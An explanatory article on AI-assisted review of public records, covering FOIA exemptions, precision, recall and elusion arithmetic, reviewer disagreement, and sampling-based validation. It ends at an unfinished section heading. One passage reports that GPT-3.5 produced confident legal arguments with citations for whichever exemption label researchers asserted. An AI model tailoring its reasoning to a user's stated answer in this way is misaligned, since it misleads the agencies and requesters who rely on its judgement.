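# Human checking of AI-assisted review in public records processing

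## How public records are reviewed, and where AI enters

Governments hold far more records than they publish, and they usually review a record before the public can see it. Records review means deciding whether a record answers a request and which parts of it may become public. The reviewer looks for material covered by an exemption, a legal ground for withholding information, such as personal privacy or national security. The exempt passages are then removed, or redacted, so that the rest can be released. A record is sensitive if it contains information that the law allows or requires an agency to withhold.

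Review can lead to wrongful release, where the agency makes public something it should have withheld, such as a witness's home address, or wrongful withholding, where it keeps back something the public had a right to see. Agencies have started to use AI to get through the work faster, mostly software that learns from examples to sort documents or mark passages. They usually promise that a person checks the result, but how well that check catches errors depends on where in the process it happens.

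### One request, from search to appeal

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), in force since 1967, lets any person ask a federal agency for its records. If a reporter asks a transport agency for its emails about a bridge contract, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply under section 552 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It can usually take up to ten more if, for example, the request covers a very large number of records.

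Staff first search for responsive records, the ones that answer the request. The statute defines a search as reviewing records "manually or by automated means", so the law expressly allows software in this step. It has no similar wording for the next step, in which a reviewer checks those records against nine exemptions. These cover classified information, internal personnel rules, matters that another statute keeps secret, trade secrets, privileged communications within government, personal privacy, law-enforcement information, bank supervision and data about wells.

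Since Congress amended the law in 2016, an agency may withhold a passage that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. A reviewer looking at a name in one of the bridge emails therefore judges both whether an exemption covers it and whether releasing it would do harm. A person or software can find the name easily, but whether releasing it would do harm depends on whether it belongs to the agency's spokesman or to an inspector who reported a colleague.

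The agency must then release any "reasonably segregable portion" of the record, and it normally marks on the page how much it removed and under which exemption. Reviewers therefore judge a record passage by passage, and often word by word. Partial release is by far the most common result. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies applied the exemptions to 824,767 requests in fiscal 2025, releasing everything in 18.9% of them, part in 74.8% and nothing in 6.3%. The department presents this as a full or partial release in almost 94% of cases. *It's time for Congress to reform FOIA* (2026), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, presents the same figures as a full or partial denial in more than 81%. Both percentages are accurate, but neither shows how many of the redactions were correct.

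If the agency denies any part of the reporter's request, its letter must name the people responsible for the denial. The reporter then has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and after that can go to federal court. The judge reviews the case afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency must justify withholding them. These procedures only correct wrongful withholding, so a person whose address was released by mistake has no appeal under FOIA and has to seek a remedy under other laws.

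Appeals are a poor measure of error, even for withholding decisions. Agencies received 32,059 appeals in fiscal 2025, about one for every 51 requests they processed, and requesters cannot see redacted text to judge whether it deserved protection. Searches are even harder to contest. Nearly 30% of processed requests ended with the agency reporting that it had no records, which may be true or may mean that the search missed them.

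### The size of the work

Federal agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and processed 1,635,055. Requests received were up 13.7% in a year and more than double the 713,168 of fiscal 2015. By the end of the year, 339,671 requests were past the legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier. The Department of Justice also reports that the equivalent full-time staff working on FOIA fell from about 5,628 to 4,823 over the same year. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), which drew on focus groups with 52 FOIA professionals and a survey of 193, states that "FOIA professionals are drowning." Request counts are only a rough guide to how much reading there is, because one request can involve a single page or a whole case file.

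Two other kinds of review produce large piles without anybody asking for a particular record. One is declassification. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, makes classified US records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically after 25 years, unless an agency invokes one of a narrower set of exemptions. In principle a classified record that nobody reviews in time becomes unclassified by default, the reverse of FOIA, where a record that nobody reviews stays closed. (An unclassified record can still contain private information, so the public may have to wait for another review.)

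The other is sensitivity review in the United Kingdom. Government departments must transfer records selected for permanent preservation to The National Archives, generally by the time the records are 20 years old. Before the transfer, each department checks them for personal data, material that could damage foreign relations and other grounds for keeping them closed. Email and shared drives arrive in bulk and badly sorted, which makes reading everything daunting.

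The US National Archives has the same problem with presidential email. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that it holds 634 million White House emails, of which the public can see less than 1%. The paper attributes this mainly to archivists' manual search for personal and other exempt information. Most of those emails are withheld because nobody has reviewed them yet, which is the strongest argument for using AI in records review.

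### What the software does

In the search step, software ranks documents by how likely they are to answer the request. The method comes from e-discovery, the exchange of electronic documents between parties to a lawsuit. A reviewer marks some documents as relevant or not, and a model learns from those marks and scores the rest so that those most likely to be relevant come first. Some products also tag documents as relevant or not without waiting for a person.

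During exemption review, the software can highlight passages that may be exempt. MITRE's *Searching for Solutions* describes such a prototype, which the non-profit research organisation built for federal agencies. One component finds names, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. Another is a language model, trained by MITRE on its own set of examples, that looks for deliberative language. This includes the opinions, suggestions and conjecture typical of officials' advice before a decision, which one of the privileges may protect. The analyst chooses whether to redact. The description is the developer's own and includes no error rates.

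More ambitious tools propose redactions and the exemption that applies to each, and a person accepts or rejects them. FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which receives 60% of all federal requests, has a tool in pre-deployment that identifies and redacts sensitive content. Other systems recommend whether to release or withhold a whole record, an approach the State Department has tried with old diplomatic cables.

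The further along this line a tool goes, the more of the legal judgement it takes over. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that redaction is a legal question too nuanced for current AI. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that agencies already redact too much, so a model that learns from their past responses will do the same. Her objection holds for tools trained on past redactions, but it applies less to a detector of Social Security numbers, because there is little dispute that those should be redacted.

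Only 18.6% of agencies reported using AI or machine learning in FOIA processing, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman. The figure comes from an early 2025 survey of agency records officers, which included six FOIA questions from OGIS and had a 99% response rate. It is uncertain because an office can use machine learning without ever deciding to adopt it. Volunteers for MuckRock, a news site about public records, went through agencies' reports from 2023 and 2024 and found some offices testing AI. Many more had machine learning already built into their search tools or planned to use AI later. OGIS encourages agencies to explore the technology but holds that it cannot replace a professional's judgement about exemptions and foreseeable harm.

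### A worked example

An invented collection illustrates the arithmetic of checking. It has 100,000 records, of which 2,000 are sensitive. A model flags 5,000 as sensitive, 1,600 of them correctly.

| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 94,600 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of records in the collection that are sensitive (2,000 out of 100,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of all sensitive records that the model flags (1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged records that are sensitive (1,600 out of 5,000, or 32%). Accuracy is the share of all records that the model classifies correctly, which includes the 1,600 sensitive records it flags and the 94,600 other records it doesn't flag (96,200 out of 100,000, or 96.2%).

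That accuracy figure means very little, even though it is high. A rule that called nothing sensitive would be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the 98,000 ordinary records and wrong about the other 2,000. It would score higher than the model while releasing every sensitive record. When few records are sensitive, accuracy mostly reflects how many are ordinary, so an agency that reports only accuracy tells the public almost nothing about either kind of error.

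Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of records that are sensitive, even if the model stays the same. This model wrongly flags 3,400 of 98,000 ordinary records, about 3.5%. If 20% of the records in a collection of the same size were sensitive, and the model still found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the rest, it would flag 16,000 sensitive records and about 2,800 ordinary ones. Precision would rise from 32% to about 85%. A vendor's precision figure from a file full of medical records is therefore a poor predictor of the product's precision on routine office email.

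All of this assumes that the 2,000 is known and that each record is either sensitive or not. In practice, reviewers have to work out both, passage by passage.

### Four places for the person

An agency could promise "human review" under any of four arrangements, but they differ greatly in what happens to the 400 sensitive records the model missed and the 3,400 ordinary ones it flagged.

The most cautious arrangement is to have a person judge every record with the AI's suggestions in view. MITRE describes its tool this way, as an aid with "always a human in the loop". Because someone reads all 100,000 records, both kinds of mistake can in principle be corrected. This arrangement also saves the least labour. The 400 missed records have no highlight on them, so catching them depends largely on whether people read an unmarked page as carefully as they would have without the software.

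If reviewers check only the records the AI flags, they read 5,000 records, a twentieth of the total. A perfect reviewer would confirm the 1,600 correct flags and clear the 3,400 false alarms, preventing every wrongful withholding. The 400 exempt records the AI missed would still be released because no one reviews them, so recall stays at 80% however good the reviewer is. A reviewer who approved every flag would also wrongly withhold 3,400 records.

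The third arrangement relies on the model's score, a number for how likely each record is to be sensitive. The agency sets two thresholds, releases records that score below the lower one, withholds those above the upper one, and has a person judge only those in between. This puts human effort where the model is worst at telling sensitive records from the rest. It also leaves the model's most confident mistakes uncorrected, both sensitive records released and harmless ones withheld. How many of the 400 records a person would review depends on how many score between the thresholds, which can't be worked out from the recall figure.

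Last, the agency can let the model's decisions stand and have a person check a random sample afterwards. A sample of 1,000 of the 95,000 records that the model left unflagged would contain about four sensitive records on average. The agency can use such a sample to estimate the elusion rate, the share of sensitive records among those set aside as not sensitive, but the check corrects errors only in the sampled records. Agencies can also combine arrangements, for instance by reading every flagged record and sampling the others. In the example, reviewers would then read 6,000 records instead of 100,000, but about 396 sensitive records would still be released unless the sample results led the agency to order a second pass.

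## What counts as an error when reviewers disagree

Real collections, unlike the invented one, do not come with a list of which records are sensitive. To count errors, researchers need a reference standard, a set of judgements they treat as correct. In records review, those judgements come from other people who read the same pages. A recall of 80% therefore means that the software found 80% of what a particular reviewer, or group of reviewers, marked as sensitive. The same software could score 60% or 90% against someone else's marks.

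A reviewer who missed a Social Security number will admit the error when somebody points to it. But two competent lawyers can read the same paragraph carefully and disagree about whether it reveals an agency's internal deliberations. An error rate usually combines slips, which the reviewer would correct on a second look, with disagreements about what the law protects, which more care won't remove.

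### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 records without seeing each other's decisions. Each marks 50 as sensitive, with 25 records in common.

| | B: sensitive | B: not sensitive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sensitive | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A: not sensitive | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agreed on 950 records, or 95%. This figure has the same weakness as the accuracy figure in the earlier example, because 925 of those records are ordinary ones that neither reviewer marked.

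Overlap is the number of records that both reviewers marked as sensitive, divided by the number that at least one of them marked, so it leaves out the ordinary records that neither marked. Here it is 25 out of 75, or 33%. When overlap is below 50%, the reviewers disagree on more than half of the records that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa keeps all the records but subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had marked 5% of the records at random, both would have marked a given record 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would have passed it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), for a chance agreement of 90.5%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. With an observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement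 than chance would produce.

Readers can't tell from either measure which reviewer was right. Whether A's or B's marks are the reference standard, the other reviewer has a recall of 50% and a precision of 50%.

### How well people find and recognise relevant documents

Most of the evidence on unaided reviewers concerns relevance, meaning whether a document answers a request. Grossman and Cormack (2011) summarise the main studies in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* before adding their own.

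The oldest study, published by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, had skilled paralegals search a collection for documents on 51 requests connected with a legal matter. They were told to find at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they read the results of their keyword searches and tried new ones until they believed they had. On average they had found 20%. They may have stopped because most of the documents they retrieved were relevant (precision was 79%) and they could not see the ones they had missed.

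Blair and Maron argued that the searchers could not have done better even if they had known how much they were missing. Gerard Salton, who also studied text retrieval, argued that they could have by broadening their queries or using the system's relevance ranking, and accepting more irrelevant documents. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly that found similar overconfidence. Most participants believed that they had found 51–60% of the relevant documents, when average recall was 7%. A FOIA officer who reports in good faith that a search was thorough could be making the same mistake.

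Those studies tested searching, whereas Ellen Voorhees (2000) tested how much people agree when they judge the same documents. She used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research exercises hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For each of 49 topics, three professional assessors judged the same documents, making nearly 15,000 judgements each across all topics. The overlap between any two of them ranged from 42.1% to 49.4%.

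The first assessor had written the description of what to look for, so it's reasonable to treat that person's judgements as correct. Measured against them, the second assessor found 52.8% of the relevant documents and the third found 61.8%, both with about 81–82% precision. Voorhees concluded that 65% precision at 65% recall was a practical upper bound for a search system, because people agree with one another at about that level.

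Grossman and Cormack describe a widespread belief among lawyers that findings like these do not apply to them, because a legal request is more precise than a research topic and lawyers are better at judging relevance. Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot (2010) studied a large set of documents that Verizon had produced for the Department of Justice during the government's review of its merger with MCI. Two independent teams of professional reviewers reread a random sample of 5,000 documents and disagreed on 1,487, almost 30%. The teams' overlap with each other was 28.1%, and each team's overlap with the original production was about 16%. These results count against the lawyers' belief, since the overlap was lower than among Voorhees's assessors.

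Oot, a senior Verizon litigator who knew the matter but had not taken part in the original review, then ruled on the 1,487 disputed documents without knowing what the first reviewers had decided. His rulings, together with everything the teams had agreed on, formed one possible reference standard, and the original production was another. Grossman and Cormack report the teams' scores against each.

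| | Recall, adjudicated standard | Precision, adjudicated standard | Recall, original production | Precision, original production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team A | 77.1% | 60.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Team B | 83.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 18.3% |

The teams' precision is about three times as high when measured against the adjudicated standard as against the original production, although their work was the same. The adjudicated standard favors the teams because it counts every document on which they agreed as correct, including any that both got wrong. The original production is also a flawed standard, and Roitblat and his colleagues did not claim to know which documents were truly relevant.

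They also had two service providers classify the documents with software. Against the original production, the providers had about the same recall as the human teams and precision 7 to 11 points higher. But switching the standard moved the human teams' precision by around 40 points, so Grossman and Cormack reasonably call the comparison inconclusive. An agency that scores an AI tool against its own past decisions faces the same uncertainty, because a poor score might mean that the tool is bad or that the past decisions were inconsistent.

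### Manual review against assisted review

Grossman and Cormack wanted a comparison in which both sides worked on the same requests and documents under the same standard. They found one in the 2009 round of TREC's legal exercise, which used seven invented requests for documents and 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. They looked at two teams that together handled five requests, one from the legal search firm H5 and one from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack led the work. The teams' staff read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection for each request and averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision.

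Grossman and Cormack compared the two teams with human reviewers who had judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for the organisers. Some reviewers were volunteer law students and others were lawyers from document-review companies. Participating teams could appeal any judgement, and a senior lawyer assigned to the request made the final ruling. If nobody appealed, the judgement stood. Grossman and Cormack scored the teams and the first-pass reviewers against the resulting standard and concluded that the two teams had done better than those reviewers would have done by reading the entire collection.

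Durusau (2011), in *The Information Explosion and a Great Article by Grossman and Cormack*, objected that Grossman and Cormack's article shows human review with better tools and does not debunk manual review. The details support him, at least for the Waterloo team, where a person looked at every document the team produced. Waterloo's reviewers went through about 50,000 documents at an average of three seconds each. That may be enough time to spot a message about fantasy football, the subject of one of the requests, but nobody could apply FOIA's exemptions passage by passage at that speed.

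The study's design also gives reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The teams could consult the senior lawyer about relevance however they chose, while the first-pass reviewers had that lawyer's written guidelines. The same lawyer then decided the appeals. Because only the teams could appeal, the process was good at exposing reviewers' mistakes that a team had reason to contest, but poor at exposing mistakes that suited the teams or that they shared. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that their standard depends on the teams having appealed diligently. I think the article is strong evidence that reading everything is not a gold standard, and much weaker evidence about how far ahead assisted review is.

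All five efforts also exceeded Voorhees's upper bound, which reflects how well people agree when they work separately. A team that spends weeks learning how one authority reads a request can match that authority more closely than an independent reviewer would, and so can software that learns from the authority's decisions.

### Exemptions are harder than relevance

Records reviewers decide which records are relevant and, harder, what the law protects. The best public evidence on the second task concerns the deliberative process privilege, part of FOIA's fifth exemption, which covers advice, opinions and proposals within government. To qualify, a passage must come before the decision it concerns and be part of the deliberation that led to it. Purely factual material usually has to be released.

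Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, needed publicly available documents that contained this kind of material, so they used Clinton Presidential Library files that had belonged to Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who worked on the White House Domestic Policy Council in the 1990s. Baron, a specialist in FOIA law, marked each paragraph as exempt or not, and a second FOIA lawyer independently marked one batch of 447 paragraphs.

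Both lawyers marked 160 paragraphs as exempt and 212 as not exempt. Baron alone marked 6 as exempt, and the second lawyer alone marked 69. They agreed on 83% of the paragraphs, with an overlap of 68% and a kappa of 0.67, which the researchers call substantial agreement. The overlap is far higher than in the relevance studies, probably in part because of the material. Baron had picked files likely to contain deliberative passages, so about half the batch was exempt, and the 447 paragraphs appear to include headers and signature blocks that no one would dispute.

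Many of the disagreements were about the talking points and question-and-answer sheets that staff write before an official speaks in public. In 2018, two rulings from the same federal trial court differed on whether agencies could withhold these documents. One held that an employee drafting talking points needs to know that the advice will stay private whether or not the speaker follows it. The other warned that protecting them would put many important public statements out of FOIA's reach. Because one ruling supports withholding talking points and the other supports releasing them, it makes little sense to call either decision a mistake.

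The two lawyers then met and settled all 75 disputed paragraphs, 62 of them as exempt. Their figures imply that, measured against the consensus, Baron had found 164 of 222 exempt paragraphs on his own, a recall of 74%, while the second lawyer had found 218, or 98%. Baron alone labeled the other batches, so if the consensus is right, those labels probably leave out some exempt material too, although talking points may be less common there. But a requester could just as fairly argue that Baron's original labels were right, because the law requires agencies to read exemptions narrowly.

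Working reviewers probably disagree more than the two in this study did, because Baron and colleagues simplified the task. They left out the foreseeable-harm test, which depends on knowledge that isn't in the document. They also treated final versions of documents as drafts and judged whole paragraphs instead of sentences or lines.

They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort text from labelled examples, mostly on the words in each paragraph. They measured the classifiers' performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. When the training and test paragraphs came from the same official's files and the same reviewer, the best classifiers scored between 70% and 83%. Marking every paragraph as exempt would score 49% on Kagan's files as Baron labelled them, and 67–68% on the batch that both lawyers read.

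The classifiers scored lower when tested on a different person's files. After training on Kagan's files, the best scored 57% on Rice's, even though Baron had labelled both. After training on Rice's, the best scored 54% on Kagan's, barely ahead of marking everything as exempt. When the researchers removed headers and signature blocks from these tests, no classifier did better than withholding every paragraph. A keyword list with words like "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid" did worse still, and on most of the collection it found only about a third of the exempt paragraphs.

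### Generative AI against human judgement

Researchers have since used the same labels to test language models, which can classify a passage from a plain question without special training. In 2023, Baron, Rollings and Oard, in *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege*, tested GPT-3.5 on 1,719 paragraphs with five different prompts. Its best F1 was 58%, compared with 70% for an earlier classifier and 62% for marking every paragraph as exempt.

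In a small test of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, researchers gave the model a passage containing two options from a memo about compensating uranium miners and told it that the passage was deliberative. The model explained coherently, with legal reasoning and case citations, why the passage was exempt. When they told it that the passage was factual, it explained, also with citations, why the passage was not exempt. A persuasive explanation from a model is therefore poor evidence that its answer is correct.

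In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two newer models at the University of Amsterdam, Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on an agency's own computers. They used about 4,500 sentences from the Clinton files, of which experts had marked 1,291 as deliberative. With a one-line question, Gemini reached 81% recall and 55% precision. The best version of Qwen, which was given worked examples and told to reason in steps, reached 80% recall and 54% precision. An older trained classifier had higher precision (73%) but lower recall (71%).

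No one decided who was right when the models and the experts disagreed. The expert marks were the standard, even though Larooij and Graus describe the task as inherently subjective. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen's recall was 40% when several copies of the model voted, half of what it achieved with the best prompt.

They rank the set-ups mainly by recall and by F2, a score that gives recall twice the weight of precision, because they consider a missed redaction worse than an unnecessary one. That is hard to dispute for a witness's address, but much less obvious for a staff member's opinion about a child-care programme, given FOIA's foreseeable-harm test. An agency that chose its tool by F2 would accept more wrongful withholding to reduce wrongful release, and it should make that choice openly.

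The other 2026 comparison comes from litigation. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues worked with a client company and an e-discovery vendor to select 1,600 documents from one of the client's past cases. They compared the human reviewers' coding with that of aiR for Review, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity. The tool reached 89% recall and 85% precision on relevance, but its results were more mixed when it assigned documents to particular issues.

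Their introduction mentions no independent person who ruled on the differences. If the human coding was the standard, 89% is the share of the reviewers' relevant documents that the tool also picked. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show which side was right when they differed. The State Department's figures for how often its model agreed with its reviewers have the same limitation. A fairer test would have someone judge the disputed documents without knowing which answer came from the software.

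The product matters for public records because, as FedScoop reports, the FOIA division of US Customs and Border Protection already uses RelativityOne, a document-review platform that learns from reviewers' decisions. But judging relevance in a lawsuit is very different from deciding the privilege questions that divided Baron and his colleague, so a good score on relevance is weak evidence of accuracy on privilege.

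### The argument from past redactions

Kunkler's objection to models trained on past responses concerns the same problem. She told FedScoop that automating redactions "almost guarantees" over-redaction at the Department of Homeland Security. Her argument holds only if agencies redact too much, a model trained on their decisions copies the habit, and nobody corrects the training examples first.

The first premise, that past redactions were excessive, is plausible but hard to measure, because somebody has to judge the redactions again and that person's reading becomes the standard. The result can depend a lot on who that person is. Of the two lawyers who read the Clinton files, one marked 229 paragraphs as exempt and the other marked 166.

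Agency practice gives better grounds for the premise. The law requires passage-by-passage release, but Baron and colleagues report that first-level reviewers often lack the time and decide document by document, with closer reading only on appeal. Training on whole documents marked as exempt would teach a model that the factual paragraphs inside them are exempt too. Decisions from before 2016 also predate the statute's foreseeable-harm requirement, so a model trained on them learns a more permissive rule for withholding than the one now in force.

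The evidence that classifiers copy their reviewer is mixed. Baron and colleagues found that classifiers did best when the same reviewer had labelled the training and test paragraphs, as one would expect if they were learning that reviewer's habits. But they also trained two classifiers on Baron's labels for other Kagan files and ran them on the 447 paragraphs that both lawyers had read. Working back from the reported scores, one flagged about 92 paragraphs for withholding and the other about 322, while Baron had marked 166. So "almost guarantees" is too strong, because the type of model and its threshold for flagging a passage can matter as much as the labels.

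McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019), in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, worry about a narrower kind of copying. A classifier might wrongly learn from old British records that members of a particular ethnic group are more likely to be terrorists, and then recommend closing a disproportionate number of records about that group. Software that learns from reviewers as they work could likewise absorb their unconscious biases. They propose using training data that reflects the real distribution of such groups and monitoring the live system's recommendations for skewed results. The paper is a position paper and reports no measured case, but an agency could start the suggested monitoring at once.

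The usual reply to the third premise is that people can correct the labels, as the MITRE researchers who built the redaction prototype described earlier have done. Branting, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records*, found two problems in the Clinton labels. Some paragraphs, such as a list under the words "The president could:", contained only facts but were labelled exempt because of the text around them. Others, such as a letter from a women's legal organisation, were full of opinion but were labelled non-exempt because they came from outside the government. The team relabelled the exempt paragraphs sentence by sentence, marking as deliberative only the sentences that were deliberative on their own, and dropped the paragraphs from outside documents.

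An agency could also avoid using its old redactions by giving a general language model a written description of the exemption. This answers Kunkler's argument but doesn't remove her worry, because a tool can over-redact without having learned to from an agency. In Larooij and Graus's test, Gemini had no example redactions in its prompt and flagged about 1,880 sentences, while the experts had marked 1,291.

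Relabelling takes expert time, which agencies are short of. FedScoop counts more than 600 departures among the government's FOIA specialists since the second Trump administration began, nearly 100 of them from Homeland Security. The department classes its planned redaction tool as "not-high impact", which exempts it from some risk-management rules that might otherwise require someone to examine the training data.

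It also matters which labels the experts reread. Branting and colleagues re-examined the paragraphs that Baron had marked as exempt. They labelled every sentence in the non-exempt paragraphs they kept as non-deliberative without rereading it, assuming that Baron would have caught anything deliberative. An agency that corrected its old decisions this way could undo some of its over-redaction, but every sensitive passage its reviewers had overlooked would stay in the training data as an example of text that is safe to release.

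## Checking a random sample: what it can show

Sensitive records that a reviewer or a model overlooks end up among the records marked harmless, which nobody has a reason to reread. An agency that can't reread them all can read a random sample and estimate how many sensitive records the rest contain. Lawyers call this validation, and they have argued about it for more than a decade because a party that searches its own files for a lawsuit has an interest in reporting that it missed little. Most of the established practice therefore concerns documents relevant to the other side's requests, but the arithmetic is the same for sensitive records.

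### From a sample to an estimate

The office first defines the population, meaning the exact set of records that the result will describe. In the invented collection, the model flagged 5,000 of 100,000 records and people read all 5,000, so the population is the 95,000 it did not flag. The office must also decide whether to count records, pages or passages. If it counts records, a personnel file with one missed phone number and a file with thirty each count as one faulty record.

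A sample can't include documents that an earlier step removed from the population. If a keyword search finds half of the relevant documents and a model then finds 70% of those, the two steps together find 35%, as Douglas Forrest points out in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for e-discovery. A sample drawn only from the keyword results would give a recall estimate of about 70%.

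Staff then draw the sample at random, so that every record in the population has the same chance of selection. Taking the first 2,000 records in the folder does not meet this requirement, and neither does replacing unreadable scans in a random sample with easier pages. Qualified people judge each sampled record under the same legal test used in the review.

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 of the 95,000 unflagged records and find 8 sensitive ones. The estimated elusion rate is 8 out of 2,000, or 0.4%. At that rate, about 380 of the 95,000 records are sensitive and were missed. Reviewers had already confirmed 1,600 sensitive records among the flagged ones, so estimated recall is 1,600 / (1,600 + 380), or about 81%. Both estimates are close to the true figures for this collection, which are 400 missed records and 80% recall.

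The estimate could easily have been further off, because another draw of 2,000 might have contained 4 sensitive records or 13. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time. For 8 finds in 2,000, the standard exact method gives an elusion rate between 0.17% and 0.79%, or between about 164 and 748 missed records. Recall is then between 68% and 91%, so the office may have missed anywhere from one in eleven sensitive records to nearly one in three.

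The range would be even wider if the office had also checked only a sample of the flagged records, because the 1,600 would then be an estimate too. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) examines several ways to calculate an interval for that case.

Narrowing the range requires reading many records. To estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, a reviewer needs a simple random sample that contains roughly 385 relevant documents, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021). When 2% of records are sensitive, the reviewer would have to read about 19,000 of the 100,000 to find that many.

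### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

An elusion rate of 0.4% sounds reassuring, but it depends heavily on how many sensitive records there were to miss.

| | Prevalence | Recall | Elusion rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model in the example | 2% | 80% | 0.4% |
| A tool that flags nothing | 2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| The same model, more sensitive collection | 20% | 80% | 4.9% |

The same problem arises in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright suit over the training of language models. The parties agreed on rules for AI document review, which a federal magistrate judge in California approved in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol* (2026) reports that the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3% (ESI stands for electronically stored information). If 2% of the documents were responsive, a tool that found none of them would meet that limit. The model in the example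 would exceed it on the collection where 20% of records are sensitive, although it finds four out of five of those records.

The Cerebras parties have some protection against this because they must also report prevalence, recall and precision, as discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger explains in her podcast episode *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. An agency that reported only the elusion rate would not have that protection.

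Their protocol also sets the sample size by a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of plus or minus 2%, which is less informative than it sounds. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) explains that a 2% margin just means a random sample of about 2,400 documents, and a 5% margin means 385. Those margins are for the worst case, where the share being estimated is near one half. When the share is around 0.4%, a margin of 2 points is five times as large as the share itself. A sample of 385 from the 95,000 unflagged records would contain one or two sensitive records on average, but about one such sample in five would contain none, and an office that drew one of those could report 100% recall.

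A 2023 dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, shows how the size of the discarded pile distorts the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. According to the law firm Sidley, Deal Genius sampled almost 2,400 of the roughly 660,000 documents that its searches had left out and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. That rate implies about 530 missed documents, though by the exact method two finds are compatible with anything from roughly 70 to 2,000. The special master, a court-appointed expert, objected that the pile contained too many irrelevant documents, so the rate might be misleading. He was right, because adding irrelevant documents to the pile lowers the rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed.

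He also pointed out that the sample contained none of the 28 documents that a later search found. This is much weaker evidence against the test, because a sample of one document in every 275 would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten, even if Deal Genius had done everything properly.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the 2,000 sampled records had included no sensitive ones. The office could not conclude that there were none among the 95,000, but it could put a limit on how many there might be. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed the problem for doctors in a 1983 article, *If nothing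 goes wrong, is everything all right?* Recent work on auditing searches, such as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), still cites it.

If a random sample of 2,000 records contains no sensitive ones, the upper bound is 0.15%, so there could still be about 140 sensitive records among the 95,000. That may be tolerable if the worst of them contains an office phone number, but it is a poor guarantee if one names a confidential informant.

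By the rule of three, the office would have to read about 28,500 records and find no informants' names to be 95% confident that fewer than 10 remain in the unflagged pile. (The exact number is nearer 24,600, because such a large sample covers much of the pile.) To be 95% confident that none remain, it would have to read 90,250 records, since a sample can reveal a single bad record only by including it. No sample of practical size can rule out an error that is both very rare and very serious. An agency worried about informants has to look for them directly, for instance by searching the records for the names on its own list.

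Some lawyers have turned the rule into a pass/fail test called accept-on-zero. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes the procedure, in which lawyers choose the highest elusion rate they would accept, calculate the sample size, and pass the review only if the sample contains no responsive document. The test is attractive because it needs a smaller sample than estimating recall does. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, puts the number of documents at about 12 divided by the prevalence, against about 400 divided by the prevalence for estimating recall. At 2% prevalence, that is 600 documents instead of 20,000.

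Dimm also warns that the test is biased in practice and likely to fail a review whose recall is adequate. In the running example, a sample of 600 unflagged records with no sensitive ones would show that the elusion rate is below 0.5%, and therefore that recall is above about 77%. The model meets that standard, with an elusion rate of 0.42%, but a sample of 600 would still contain at least one sensitive record about 92% of the time. The office would then be tempted to draw another sample, and if it kept drawing until one had no sensitive records, the review would eventually pass whatever the true elusion rate was.

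### Sampling some records more heavily

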